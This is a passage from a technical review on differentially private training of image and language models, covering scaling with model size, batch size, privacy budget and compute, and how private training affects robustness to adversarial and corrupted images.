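In *ViP*, Yu, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) used a masked autoencoder (MAE), which hides 75% of an image's patches and trains a ViT encoder and a small decoder to fill in the missing pixels, so each loss depends on a single image. They first trained the network without privacy on more than a million computer-generated textures, which contain nobody's data. They then trained it on 233 million images from the web-scraped LAION-400M dataset, using a private version of the AdamW optimiser at ε = 8.

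To test the encoder, they froze it and trained a linear classifier on its features, a method called linear probing. They trained the classifier on ImageNet without differential privacy, so the ε covers only the web images.

| Model | Trained weights | ImageNet accuracy after textures only | After private training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViP-Small | 62 million | 46.0% | 49.6% | 3.6 points |
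| ViP-Base | 99 million | 49.8% | 55.7% | 5.9 |
| ViP-Large | 233 million | 50.2% | 58.0% | 7.8 |

(The count for ViP-Large is the published one, but an encoder with its 24 layers and width of 1,024 should have about 300 million weights on its own.)

Private accuracy rose with model size on ImageNet and three other datasets. Moving from Base to Large added 0.4 points before private training (the textures-only column) and 2.3 points after it. The larger network's lead therefore came partly from learning more from the private images, not only from a better start or from giving the classifier more features.

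However, the benefit of size depended on the textures. When Yu and colleagues started from random weights, larger networks no longer learned faster than smaller ones, and the accuracy gap between the largest and smallest shrank considerably. This fits the earlier evidence that slow learning holds back large private networks.

Pre-training on textures also accounts for most of ViP's success in private fine-tuning. ViP-Base reached 50.3% on ImageNet when fine-tuned at ε = 8, about 11 points above the best private result from scratch. The same network pre-trained only on textures reached 48.9%, so private training on 233 million photographs added 1.4 points.

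### DP-Cap

In *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning*, Sander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained DP-Cap, a model that writes captions. Its encoder turns an image into features, and its decoder predicts the caption one word or word fragment at a time. They expected the network to learn more from each example by captioning than by reconstructing pixels, because a caption summarises an image in a few words. They trained it on 233 million image-caption pairs at ε = 8, again after texture pre-training.

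The table gives ImageNet accuracy for a linear probe trained on the full training set and for one trained on ten labelled images per class. The weight counts include the decoder.

| Model | Trained weights | Full linear probe | Ten images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-Cap-Tiny | 59 million | 57.5% | 25.2% |
| DP-Cap-Small | 115 million | 61.1% | 28.9% |
| DP-Cap-Base | 190 million | 63.4% | 31.8% |
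| DP-Cap-Large | 407 million | 65.8% | 34.0% |

Sander and colleagues tuned the settings on the Base model and reused them for the other sizes, which may understate how well those sizes can perform. Larger models were not always more accurate. On a test of matching attributes to the right objects, accuracy rose from 79.1% for Tiny to 82.4% for Base, then fell to 80.1% for Large. Sander and colleagues expect that a much larger model could do worse overall if the noise becomes too strong relative to the gradient, but they did not find a size at which this happened.

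The gap between private and non-private accuracy is known only for the Base models. On the same images, a non-private MAE reached 62.5% on the full linear probe and ViP-Base 56.5%, a gap of 6.0 points. The non-private captioner reached 77.5% and DP-Cap-Base 63.4%, a gap of 14.1 points. Captioning gave the better private model but also lost more accuracy to privacy. Neither group trained non-private models at other sizes, so their results do not show how the gap changes with model size.

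There seems to be no clear successor at this scale. Bao and Bindschaedler describe ViP and DP-Cap in their 2025 review of private training. *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution* (2026) studies contrastive learning, which the DP-Cap paper listed as an open problem.

### Large batches and large datasets

DP-Cap used batches of 1.3 million pairs. A larger batch lowers the noise on each weight, σC/B, as long as σ does not have to rise in proportion. Sander and colleagues trained with two settings that both give ε = 8 after 5,708 steps:

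- With B = 98,000 and σ = 0.474, σ/B is 4.8 × 10⁻⁶.
- With B = 1.3 million and σ = 0.728, σ/B is 5.6 × 10⁻⁷.

The batch is 13 times as large, but σ rises by only about half, so the noise on each weight falls by a factor of 8.6. DP-Cap-Base's accuracy on the full linear probe rose from 50.6% to 63.4%. ViP-Base gained much less from the same change, going from 53.4% to 56.5%, so the captioner overtook it. Sander and colleagues do not know why captioning benefits so much more.

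A batch of 1.3 million pairs is useful only with a very large dataset. It is about 0.6% of DP-Cap's data, so each pair is absent from most steps and σ can stay low. A batch of that size would contain every image in ImageNet. Training at ε = 8 for 5,708 steps that each use all of ImageNet would require σ ≈ 56, according to the approximation for ε from Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles. The noise on each weight would be nearly 80 times as large as in DP-Cap.

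Sander and colleagues cut the dataset to 1% of its size and reduced the batch in proportion, which kept σ and ε almost unchanged but made the noise on each weight 100 times as large. Accuracy with ten images per class fell from 31.8% to 8.1%. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, ViP-Base trained with batches of 8,192 reached only 43.9% on ImageNet, almost six points below its accuracy before private training began, because the noise had damaged features the network already had.

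These batches also allow a network as large as DP-Cap-Large to learn under differential privacy. The noise vector has length σC√p/B, which is about 0.011C for DP-Cap-Large, with 407 million weights, and about 1.7C for De and colleagues' WRN-40-4 on CIFAR-10, with only 9 million. The larger dataset and batch reduced the noise far more than the extra weights increased it.

### A scaling law fitted to language models

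A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that gives a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the length of training. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide the most complete scaling law for private training in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. Their models process text, so the numbers may not hold for images.

They trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights to predict hidden words in text. Every run used batches of 1,024 sequences and up to 128,000 steps. They tried 18 noise levels, plus training without noise, and up to three learning rates.

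They scaled gradients so that C = 1 and varied the noise-batch ratio σ/B directly, instead of choosing a privacy budget for each run. They assumed that runs with the same σ/B have about the same loss whatever the batch size. Given a budget, a dataset size N, a batch size and a number of steps, a privacy accountant computes the required σ/B, and the fitted law then predicts the loss. One set of runs can therefore be used to predict the loss for many budgets and dataset sizes.

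Their main results come from interpolating between measured losses. They also fitted a formula, which is less accurate but easier to interpret. With p for the number of weights and m for the number of examples processed, including repeats, it is

loss = L₀ + a/p^0.47 + b/m^0.12 + c · s^0.95 · p^0.07,

where L₀, a, b and c are constants and s is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with σ/B:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−(log(σ/B) + 8)/1.6)).

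The last term, which measures the effect of the noise, grows very slowly with model size. A model with ten times as many weights has a noise vector 3.2 times as long, but its noise term is only 17% larger. With the same increase in size, the second term, which measures how much a model's limited size hurts its performance, falls by 66%.

The formula separates the two measures of privacy's effect. Without noise, s is zero and the last term vanishes, so the gap in loss between a private and a non-private model of the same size, trained on the same number of examples, equals the noise term. This gap widens slightly as models grow. A larger private model can still have a lower loss than a smaller one, because the second term usually shrinks by more than the noise term grows.

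Private loss does not fall forever. For fixed m and σ/B, it is lowest where the two terms that contain p balance:

p* = (0.47a / (0.07 · c · s^0.95))^(1/0.54).

If s doubles, this best size falls by a factor of about 3.4. That figure is only a rough estimate, because McKenna and colleagues chose the form of s to match the shape of their curves.

### How the best size depends on compute, data and privacy

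With limited compute, the best model size is even smaller. Training compute is roughly proportional to p·B·T, where T is the number of steps. Doubling p with compute and T fixed means halving B, which can nearly double the noise on each weight. A smaller batch does far less harm in training without privacy.

For a dataset of 100 million sequences and 10²² operations, McKenna and colleagues estimate that the best model size is about 100 million weights with privacy, compared with about 10 billion without it. If ε decreases while compute and data stay fixed, the best choice shifts towards a smaller model, a larger batch and fewer steps. At low compute this shift is small, and many combinations come within 1% of the lowest loss.

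More compute eventually stops helping unless the privacy budget or the dataset also grows. The table shows the best model size at about that point for each combination of privacy budget and dataset size.

| Training sequences | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.6 million | 4.6 million | 17 million | 20 million |
| 1 million | 4.6 million | 19 million | 17 million | 49 million |
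| 10 million | 17 million | 49 million | 70 million | 330 million |
| 100 million | 130 million | 330 million | 330 million | 330 million |

Compute differs from cell to cell in the table. For 10 million sequences, it is more than a thousand times as large at ε = 64 as at ε = 1, so the table shows the joint effect of privacy and compute. The repeated values of 4.6 million and 330 million are close to the sizes of two BERT models and may partly reflect which models the researchers trained.

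In every row, training on ten times as much data at ε = 4 gives almost exactly the same loss as loosening the privacy budget to ε = 64 with the original dataset. For 10 million sequences, either change lowers the loss from 2.81 to 1.66.

Two assumptions make these estimates uncertain. The measured runs made less than one pass through the data, but the best settings for 10 million sequences at ε = 4 amount to about 240 passes, and the law does not account for repeated text being less useful. The assumption about batch size also failed in some tests. At one noise-batch ratio, the smallest BERT model reached a final loss of 3.59 with batches of 128 and 4.06 with batches of 8,192. McKenna and colleagues could not explain this difference, but the curves for batches of 2,048 and 8,192 were close together.

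### VaultGemma

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), including McKenna, used a refined version of the law to train a language model with 1 billion weights from scratch at ε ≤ 2. The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a long document split across several sequences gets weaker protection.

The training run used batches of about 518,000 sequences, a noise multiplier of σ = 0.614 and 100,000 steps. This is about 53,000 tokens per weight, compared with 20 under a common rule of thumb for non-private training. The scaling law's estimate of the final loss was within 1% of the true value.

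This is good evidence that the method can estimate the loss of a large private run, but weaker evidence about the best model size, because the team trained no smaller or larger model with the same compute. They had also refitted the scaling law with more careful learning-rate tuning, so the result does not test the original BERT numbers.

The table compares VaultGemma with two non-private models on three benchmarks.

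| Model | ARC-Easy (science questions) | HellaSwag (sentence completion) | TriviaQA (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. This roughly holds on two of these benchmarks, but GPT-2 scores well above VaultGemma on HellaSwag. The differences between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 do not reflect private training alone, because VaultGemma uses the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2.

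### Would the same law hold for images?

No comparable fitted law seems to exist for vision models. TAN offers a way to tune a given network with little compute, and DP-μP, from Wang and colleagues, transfers learning rates between widths, but neither gives the loss as a function of size, data, compute and privacy.

The part of the scaling law that depends only on privacy accounting applies to images. McKenna and colleagues note that increasing the batch size brings diminishing returns beyond roughly N√(ε/T), where N is the number of training examples and T is the number of steps. For 5,708 steps at ε = 8, this threshold is about 9 million examples for DP-Cap's dataset and 48,000 for ImageNet.

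DP-Cap's results also suggest that extra compute may be better used for longer training than for a larger model. Both DP-Cap-Large and the Base model made 32 passes through the data, which took 13 days on 128 graphics processors for Large and 5 days for Base. Large used 2.6 times the compute and scored 2.2 points higher with ten images per class. Using a simulation that required little compute, Sander and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of passes for the Base model would add about 5 points, with σ raised to keep ε at 8. If a full run confirmed this, the best size for that amount of compute would be below 407 million weights, even though accuracy was still rising with size.

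Several features of vision training could change the best size:

- Image datasets are often small. ImageNet has about a million images, a scale at which the language law gives a best size of under 20 million weights for ε between 4 and 16. The best private ImageNet network trained from scratch has about 26 million, but nobody has shown that a larger one would do worse.
- The language law does not cover the use of several augmented copies per image, which makes each step more useful but multiplies the compute.
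- Convolutional networks may need fewer steps than a transformer. They also apply the same weights at many positions, so their compute is not simply proportional to their number of weights.
- Pre-training on textures or public images changes how much a large network has to learn under privacy. In ViP, it determined whether size helped much at all.
- The training task affects how well a network uses large batches, as the difference between ViP and DP-Cap shows.
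- The best optimiser may differ. Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, tested a private version of Muon, an optimiser that evens out the strength of an update across directions. On CIFAR-10 it had the lowest average test loss at all but one batch size. On a small language model, a private version of Adam did better near the best batch size.

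## Whether larger private models are more or less robust

All the accuracies so far come from unaltered test images. A network can classify those well and still fail when someone changes the pixels slightly. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Bu and Zhang, 2022) cites a ResNet-50 trained without privacy that classifies 76.1% of ImageNet test images correctly. Its accuracy falls to zero when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 4/255 of the brightness range, a change people barely notice.

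### Robust accuracy and how attacks estimate it

Robust accuracy is the share of test images a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them within a stated limit γ. Many papers write ε for this limit, which is easy to confuse with the privacy budget. An L∞ limit means no pixel changes by more than γ. An L2 limit means the whole change, treated as one vector, has length at most γ. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images.

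The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Like training, it uses gradients, but it takes them with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. Under an L∞ limit, it works as follows.

1. Start from the original image or a random point close to it.
2. Compute how the model's loss changes with each pixel.
3. Move every pixel by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any pixel that has changed by more than γ back to the limit, then repeat from step 2, usually 20 to 40 times.

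An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size γ. Both attacks can miss harmful changes, so the measured accuracy is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

Three questions about privacy and robustness need separate answers:

- Does private training make a network of a given size less robust?
- Is a large private network more robust than a small private one?
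- Does the robustness lost to privacy grow or shrink with size?

Almost all the research compares private and non-private networks at a single size. Larger private models had higher clean accuracy in the fine-tuning results, but this does not settle the other two questions, because clean and robust accuracy can move in opposite directions.

### Less robust private networks on MNIST

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained a small convolutional network on MNIST without privacy and with DP-SGD at ε below 5. Clean accuracy was 99.1% without privacy and 96.5% with it, a gap of 2.6 points. Under 40 steps of PGD with γ = 0.1 (about 25/255), accuracy was 80.4% without privacy and 60.9% with it, a gap of 19.6 points. At γ = 0.3, both networks' accuracy was 1% or below, which left almost no gap.

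They also estimated how far each test image was from the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. The average distance was about 15% shorter in the private network. Its loss also curved more sharply as the pixels changed. On CIFAR-10 the distance was 11% shorter, but the two networks' clean accuracies, 81.3% and 70.1%, were too far apart for a useful comparison under attack.

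Private training also reduced robustness to ordinary image corruption. On MNIST-C, a version of MNIST with corruptions such as blur, fog and rotation, average accuracy was 90.7% without privacy and 74.7% with it. The gap varied widely with the type of corruption. When the brightness was changed, the private network scored 27.6% and the non-private one 96.7%, while under JPEG compression the gap was no wider than on clean digits. Raising the privacy noise σ from 0.7 to 1.5 lowered the private network's average from 77.4% to 73.5%.

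### Gradient masking

Tursynbek and colleagues found an apparent benefit in one test. With a large clipping norm C, the private network's accuracy under FGSM stopped falling as the attack got stronger, and it levelled off higher when they raised C further.

Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, attribute this effect to gradient masking. A gradient attack uses the gradients to choose which way to change each pixel. If most of the gradients are zero and the rest are huge, as in some of their private networks, they give no useful direction and the attack fails, even though small changes to the image could still fool the network.

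They tested this with a boundary attack, which uses no gradients. It starts from an image the model misclassifies and moves it towards the original, checking at each step that the model still gets it wrong. The table shows how often the attack succeeded within an L2 distance of 1, on MNIST digits the model had classified correctly before the attack.

| Training | Custom network | LeNet |
|---|---|---|
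| Without privacy | 19.1% | 27.5% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 21.6% | 38.5% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 86.9% | 57.2% |
| σ = 2, C = 10 | 98.3% | 65.2% |

The boundary attack almost always succeeded against the custom network with σ = 2 and C = 10, even though the network had looked fairly robust under PGD, which stopped improving after about ten steps.

Boenisch and colleagues list several warning signs of gradient masking. Without masking, a many-step attack should beat a one-step attack, a gradient attack should beat one without gradients, and more steps or a looser limit on the perturbation should raise the success rate. An attack with no limit should always succeed.

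The table also shows that the privacy budget does not determine the loss of robustness. ε does not depend on C, so the two networks with σ = 1.3 in each column are equally private. Boenisch and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.05 throughout, so raising C tenfold also made the noise in each weight update ten times as large. Much of the harm could come from a poor combination of C and learning rate. The evidence of harm is mixed at C = 1, where the boundary attack, when limited to an L2 distance of 2, succeeded slightly less often on both private networks with σ = 1.3 than on their non-private versions.

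### Robustness after tuning the learning rate

Bu and Zhang tested these settings on SimCLRv2, a network that had learned its features from unlabelled ImageNet images. They privately trained only a linear classifier on top of it for CIFAR-10, at ε = 2. The table gives accuracy for several learning rates, all with the same privacy guarantee. The attack was 20 steps of PGD at 2/255.

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
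|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 84.4% | 75.5% |
| 1/64 | 89.5% | 81.0% |
| 1/16 | 91.8% | 78.9% |
| 1/4 | 92.5% | 58.3% |
| 1/2 | 92.7% | 27.0% |

Changing only the learning rate moved robust accuracy by 54 points. Tuning for clean accuracy, as almost everyone does, would have selected the least robust model in the table. The same happened without privacy, where robust accuracy ranged from 79.6% to 41.8%.

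A comparison at one size therefore depends on how the experimenter chose the settings. Bu and Zhang compared three choices. The last was adversarial training, in which the model trains on images that an attack has altered.

| Settings | Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best clean accuracy | ε = 2 | 92.87% | 33.21% | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| | Without privacy | 94.55% | 59.56% | 15.99% | 0.00% |
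| Best robust accuracy | ε = 2 | 89.69% | 81.05% | 68.85% | 39.63% |
| | Without privacy | 94.29% | 79.79% | 53.56% | 8.14% |
| Adversarial training | ε = 2 | 90.46% | 83.83% | 75.56% | 53.61% |
| | Without privacy | 93.42% | 89.07% | 83.07% | 66.99% |

With both models tuned for robustness, the private model led by 1.3 points at 2/255 and by 15 points at 4/255, though its clean accuracy was 4.6 points lower. Private training therefore does not always reduce robustness. Adversarial training reversed the result, making the non-private model more robust than the private one at every limit, with higher clean accuracy too. Someone who cares about robustness would use adversarial training, so the private model still does worse in the comparison that matters most in practice. Similarly, *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private* (2022) cites an earlier theoretical result that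 learning a linear classifier that is both private and robust takes more data than learning one with either property alone.

The paper's description of the SimCLRv2 tests leaves unclear whether PGD altered the pixels or the features that the frozen network computes from them. Two results suggest it altered the features. At 4/255, the private model's accuracy was 69.7% after one attack step and 68.9% after 20, as expected if the attacked model is linear. The non-private model was also unusually robust for one without adversarial training, keeping 63.3% accuracy under an L2 attack of 0.5, while an ordinary ResNet-50 in the same comparison kept 0.3%. If the attack altered features, the results describe only the final layer's robustness, and an attacker who changes pixels could do much more damage.

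Bu and Zhang's results on Fashion-MNIST avoid this problem because they trained a whole convolutional network from scratch. Clean accuracy was 89.8% without privacy and 86.0% at ε = 2. Under PGD at 8/255, however, accuracy was 47.2% without privacy, 54.6% at ε = 2 and 60.5% at ε = 8. The settings came from Tramèr and Boneh, who chose them for clean accuracy, so the benefit did not depend on tuning for robustness. But all the attacks used gradients, so gradient masking may have inflated the private network's accuracy under attack.

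### Why clipping could help a linear classifier

Bu and Zhang explain the benefit with a simple model. One class of data spreads widely around +1 and the other lies tightly around −1. The classifier is a boundary between the classes, and training determines only its position.

In an example with a single feature, the standard deviation is 0.8 in the wide class and 0.2 in the tight one. By their formulas, the boundary with the fewest errors on clean data is at about −0.50, where the error rate is 1.8%. It is close to the tight class because many members of the wide class fall far to the left. An attacker who can shift each point by 0.3 raises the error rate to 11.2% by pushing many members of the tight class across the boundary. Moving the boundary to −0.29 raises the clean error to 2.7% but lowers the error under attack to 6.4%.

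Ordinary training moves the boundary left, towards −0.50, because misplaced members of the wide class have large gradients. Clipping with a small C removes their extra influence, so the boundary can stay nearer the middle, where it is more robust. In this account, clipping makes the model robust, and the noise only adds random variation.

The paper proves that the private classifier is more accurate under attack than the best clean classifier if the private boundary lies between the best position for clean accuracy and the best position for robust accuracy, and the attack is not too strong. No linear classifier can then have both higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy than the private one.

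The argument is weakest where it claims that clipping leads to that position. If C is so small that all gradients have equal length, and the classes are equally common, then the pulls from the two sides cancel wherever the boundary is. Clipping keeps the boundary from leaving a robust position but does not move it there, so the outcome depends on the starting point, the learning rate and the number of steps. This may be why the learning rate matters so much in the experiments.

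The model also has only one trained number. It cannot show what happens when DP-SGD adds noise to millions of weights.

### Training all layers on face photographs

Bu and Zhang fine-tuned whole networks to recognise smiling in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They used a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights and a ViT with 6 million, both pre-trained on ImageNet, and attacked them with PGD at 2/255.

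| Network | Accuracy | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Clean | 80.10% | 85.10% | 88.48% | 91.91% |
| | Robust | 1.26% | 0.47% | 1.03% | 1.19% |
| ViT | Clean | 92.30% | 92.33% | 92.09% | 92.87% |
| | Robust | 1.42% | 2.02% | 10.35% | 0.08% |

The task has only two answers, so a robust accuracy near zero means the attack reversed almost every correct prediction. At 4/255, every model's robust accuracy was 0.01% or lower. Bu and Zhang conclude that the private models are almost as robust as the non-private ones, if not more so. These numbers support that, but comparing models that all fail almost completely gives little evidence about how privacy affects robustness. Bu and Zhang had not tuned the settings for robustness, and doing so might have raised all the results.

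A weaker attack shows a clearer difference between the ResNet-18 models. Under PGD with an L2 limit of 0.25, accuracy was 66.9% without privacy, 57.4% at ε = 8 and 47.0% at ε = 2. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of this difference, because the non-private model kept 73% of its clean accuracy under attack, while the private ones kept 65% at ε = 8 and 59% at ε = 2. Privacy therefore reduced robustness when DP-SGD trained every layer and the attack was weak enough to show a difference.

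### How noise could help an attacker

Xu and Chen, whose freezing method was discussed earlier, offer a theory of this harm for a two-layer convolutional network. Each of their artificial images has a feature patch and a noise patch, as in Ding and colleagues' analysis. The network averages the outputs of m filters per class.

The noise in DP-SGD makes the filters respond partly to random patterns unrelated to the class. These responses matter little on ordinary images, which rarely contain such patterns, but an attacker can add the patterns on purpose. The noise also increases the filters' norms as training goes on, and a filter with a larger norm reacts more strongly to the same small change in the image.

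Research on other privacy defences has found a similar link. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) examined three defences against attackers who reconstruct training images, none of which is DP-SGD. The defences that leaked less also had lower robust accuracy, and the paper attributes their privacy to features that are easy to attack. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports the same relationship across a wider range of defences.

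A low effective dimension protects clean accuracy from noise but doesn't protect robust accuracy, as a linear classifier illustrates. Suppose the classifier has one weight for each of d pixels, and noise has left an error of typical size s in every weight. As in the theory of effective dimension, most of this error never affects a clean prediction, because real images vary in only a few directions. But an attacker can move the image in the unused directions, and a change of length γ can shift the classifier's score by about γs√d.

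In this argument, d is the number of pixels. The argument implies that private models will be easier to attack on larger images, but not that wider networks will be, because widening a network does not give the attacker more pixels to change.

### What the bounds imply about width

Xu and Chen's theorems do contain the width m. Let s be the noise in each coordinate of an averaged update (σC/B in the earlier notation), and let F be the length of the class feature divided by s. Their upper bound on the clean test loss has a privacy term of order

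m / (aΛF),

where a is the share of training images with that feature and Λ measures how much of the gradient survives clipping. With everything else fixed, this term doubles when m doubles.

An attack with limit γ adds at most a quantity of order

( T·C/m + s·√(Td)/m + √d·σ₀ ) · γ · d^(1−1/q),

where T is the number of steps, d is now the number of values in a patch, σ₀ is the spread of the starting weights, and q is 2 for an L2 attack and infinite for an L∞ attack. The two parts that build up during training shrink as 1/m. The part due to the starting weights does not change with width.

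The bound on loss under attack is the sum of the clean bound and this addition, so one part grows with width and another shrinks. Taken literally, the bound favours some intermediate width, but the number of steps may also need to change with width. Another part of the bound shrinks during training at a rate that depends on T/m, so a network twice as wide needs about twice as many steps to shrink it by the same amount. At a fixed privacy budget, s grows as √T. If T grows in proportion to m, both shrinking parts therefore stay constant, and the attack term no longer favours wider networks.

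Even this does not establish that wide private networks are less robust, because the true loss may be far below its upper bound. If the bound is 2 for a narrow network and 4 for a wide one, the actual losses could still be 1 and 0.5. Xu and Chen's lower bound on the expected clean loss has no m in its privacy term, so their theory allows for clean loss that does not rise with width. Even together, the two bounds do not determine whether robustness increases or decreases with width.

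Xu and Chen's experiments do not show whether larger private models are more or less robust either, because they kept m at 32 in the tests on artificial data. In those tests, the loss under attack rose with the noise for some groups of images. On real images at ε = 3, PGD at 4/255 lowered LeNet's accuracy on MNIST from 97% to 95% and a convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58% to 3%. When the MNIST digits were shrunk by adding a 50% border, clean accuracy was still 95%, but accuracy under attack was only 50%. They report no non-private results for these tests on real images, so privacy may not be the reason for the drop.

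### Certified robustness

A certificate avoids the problem of weak attacks, because it guarantees that no change within a given distance can alter the prediction. Wu, Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, combined private training with randomised smoothing, the most common way to get one. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to many copies of an image and let the model classify each copy. The most frequent answer is the prediction. If it has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, no change shorter than

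r = (τ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With τ = 0.25 and only two classes, certifying a radius of 0.25 requires the winning class to get at least 84% of the votes. (The probabilities are estimates from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability.)

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a radius of at least r. The table shows certified accuracy at r = 0.25, with τ = 0.25 and ε = 3 for the private models. The two MNIST tasks use a four-layer convolutional network trained from scratch, and CIFAR-10 uses a pre-trained CrossViT-Tiny.

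| Dataset | Without privacy | DP-SGD | DP-SGD with noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83.6% | 88.3% | 95.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 55.5% | 53.2% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.5% | 3.3% | 41.8% |

Plain DP-SGD helped on MNIST and hurt on the other two datasets, so private training has no consistent effect on robustness, even without the complication of gradient masking. For the last column, Wu and colleagues also trained on noisy copies of each image, which they handled as De and colleagues had handled crops and mirror images. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 38 points and lowered clean accuracy by about two. The non-private baseline was trained without noisy copies, so the last column does not show that private models are more robust than non-private ones trained the same way.

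Wu and colleagues also found a likely reason for the weakness of plain DP-SGD. Most MNIST test images had small gradients with respect to their pixels, but a separate group had very large ones, which makes those images easy to attack. The researchers think clipping causes this by reducing the influence of unusual images, which the network then never learns properly.

### The missing comparison of sizes

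No published study seems to have measured robust accuracy across several sizes of one private architecture. Bu and Zhang called this an open question in 2022. Since larger private models tend to have higher clean accuracy, they asked whether robustness also improves with size, or at least persists.

The CelebA comparison between ResNet-18 and the ViT doesn't show whether larger private models are more or less robust. ResNet-18 has almost twice as many weights as the ViT, but the two also differ in architecture, and ResNet-18's clean accuracy at ε = 2 was 12 points lower. Both used the same learning rate and clipping norm, which may have suited one better than the other. Nearly all the robust accuracies were also too close to zero to rank the two.

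Boenisch and colleagues' two MNIST networks also differ in size. Based on the layers they list, LeNet has more than 900,000 weights and the custom network about 26,000. At σ = 1.3 and C = 1, private training raised the boundary attack's success rate by 11 points on the large network and 2.5 on the small one. At C = 10, the increases were 30 points on the large network and 68 on the small one. Which network loses more robustness under private training therefore depends on the clipping norm. The networks also differ in their filters and pooling, so these results may have little to do with size.

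Evidence on damaged or unfamiliar images is just as limited. The MNIST-C results come from a single network. Xu and Chen pre-trained models on upright CIFAR-10 images, then privately fine-tuned and tested them on rotated ones. ResNet-18 was more accurate than a much smaller convolutional network with no rotation (91% versus 70%), but less accurate at 45 degrees (43% versus 51%). This is weak evidence that a larger private model may depend more on public data that resembles the private data. Without non-private runs for comparison, the drop could just as well be due to the two architectures.

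*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested how model size affects robustness without differential privacy, a comparison that is missing for private models. It multiplied the number of filters in every layer of Inception v3, an ImageNet network, by factors from 0.5 to 2. At each width, it trained one model normally and one with adversarial training, and measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy. With normal training, a medium width was the most robust. With adversarial training, robustness to one-step attacks rose steadily with width, and robustness to many-step attacks mostly did. The effect of size may also depend on the training method in private models.

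A private version of this sweep could use Wide-ResNets of one depth and four or five widths, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, at ε = 8 and without privacy. A second set could use ViTs of several sizes with identical public pre-training. Plotting the robust accuracy of the private networks against their number of weights would show whether larger private models are more robust. To see whether larger models also lose more robustness when trained privately, one could subtract each private network's robust accuracy from that of the same network trained without privacy, and plot the difference against the number of weights.

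Several details would decide whether the results mean anything:

- Each size needs its own search over learning rates and clipping norms, once for clean accuracy and once for robust accuracy on validation images. Bu and Zhang's 54-point range shows how badly shared settings could mislead.
- Every layer should be trainable, and the attack should change pixels.
- The limits should start well below 2/255, so that no model is stuck near zero, and the report should include the share of clean accuracy that survives.
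- PGD needs a gradient-free attack beside it to detect masking, and certified accuracy would give a lower limit to set against the upper limit from attacks.
- Each combination needs several random seeds, because private accuracy can vary by several points between runs.
- The same models should also classify corrupted images, which takes no further training.

Adversarial training at each size would show whether the pattern in Inception v3 also holds for private models. Training with clipping but no noise would test Bu and Zhang's explanation against Xu and Chen's. If clipping makes private models robust and noise makes them fragile, the models trained without noise should be more robust than the private ones at every size, and the difference would show how much of the harm from noise depends on width.
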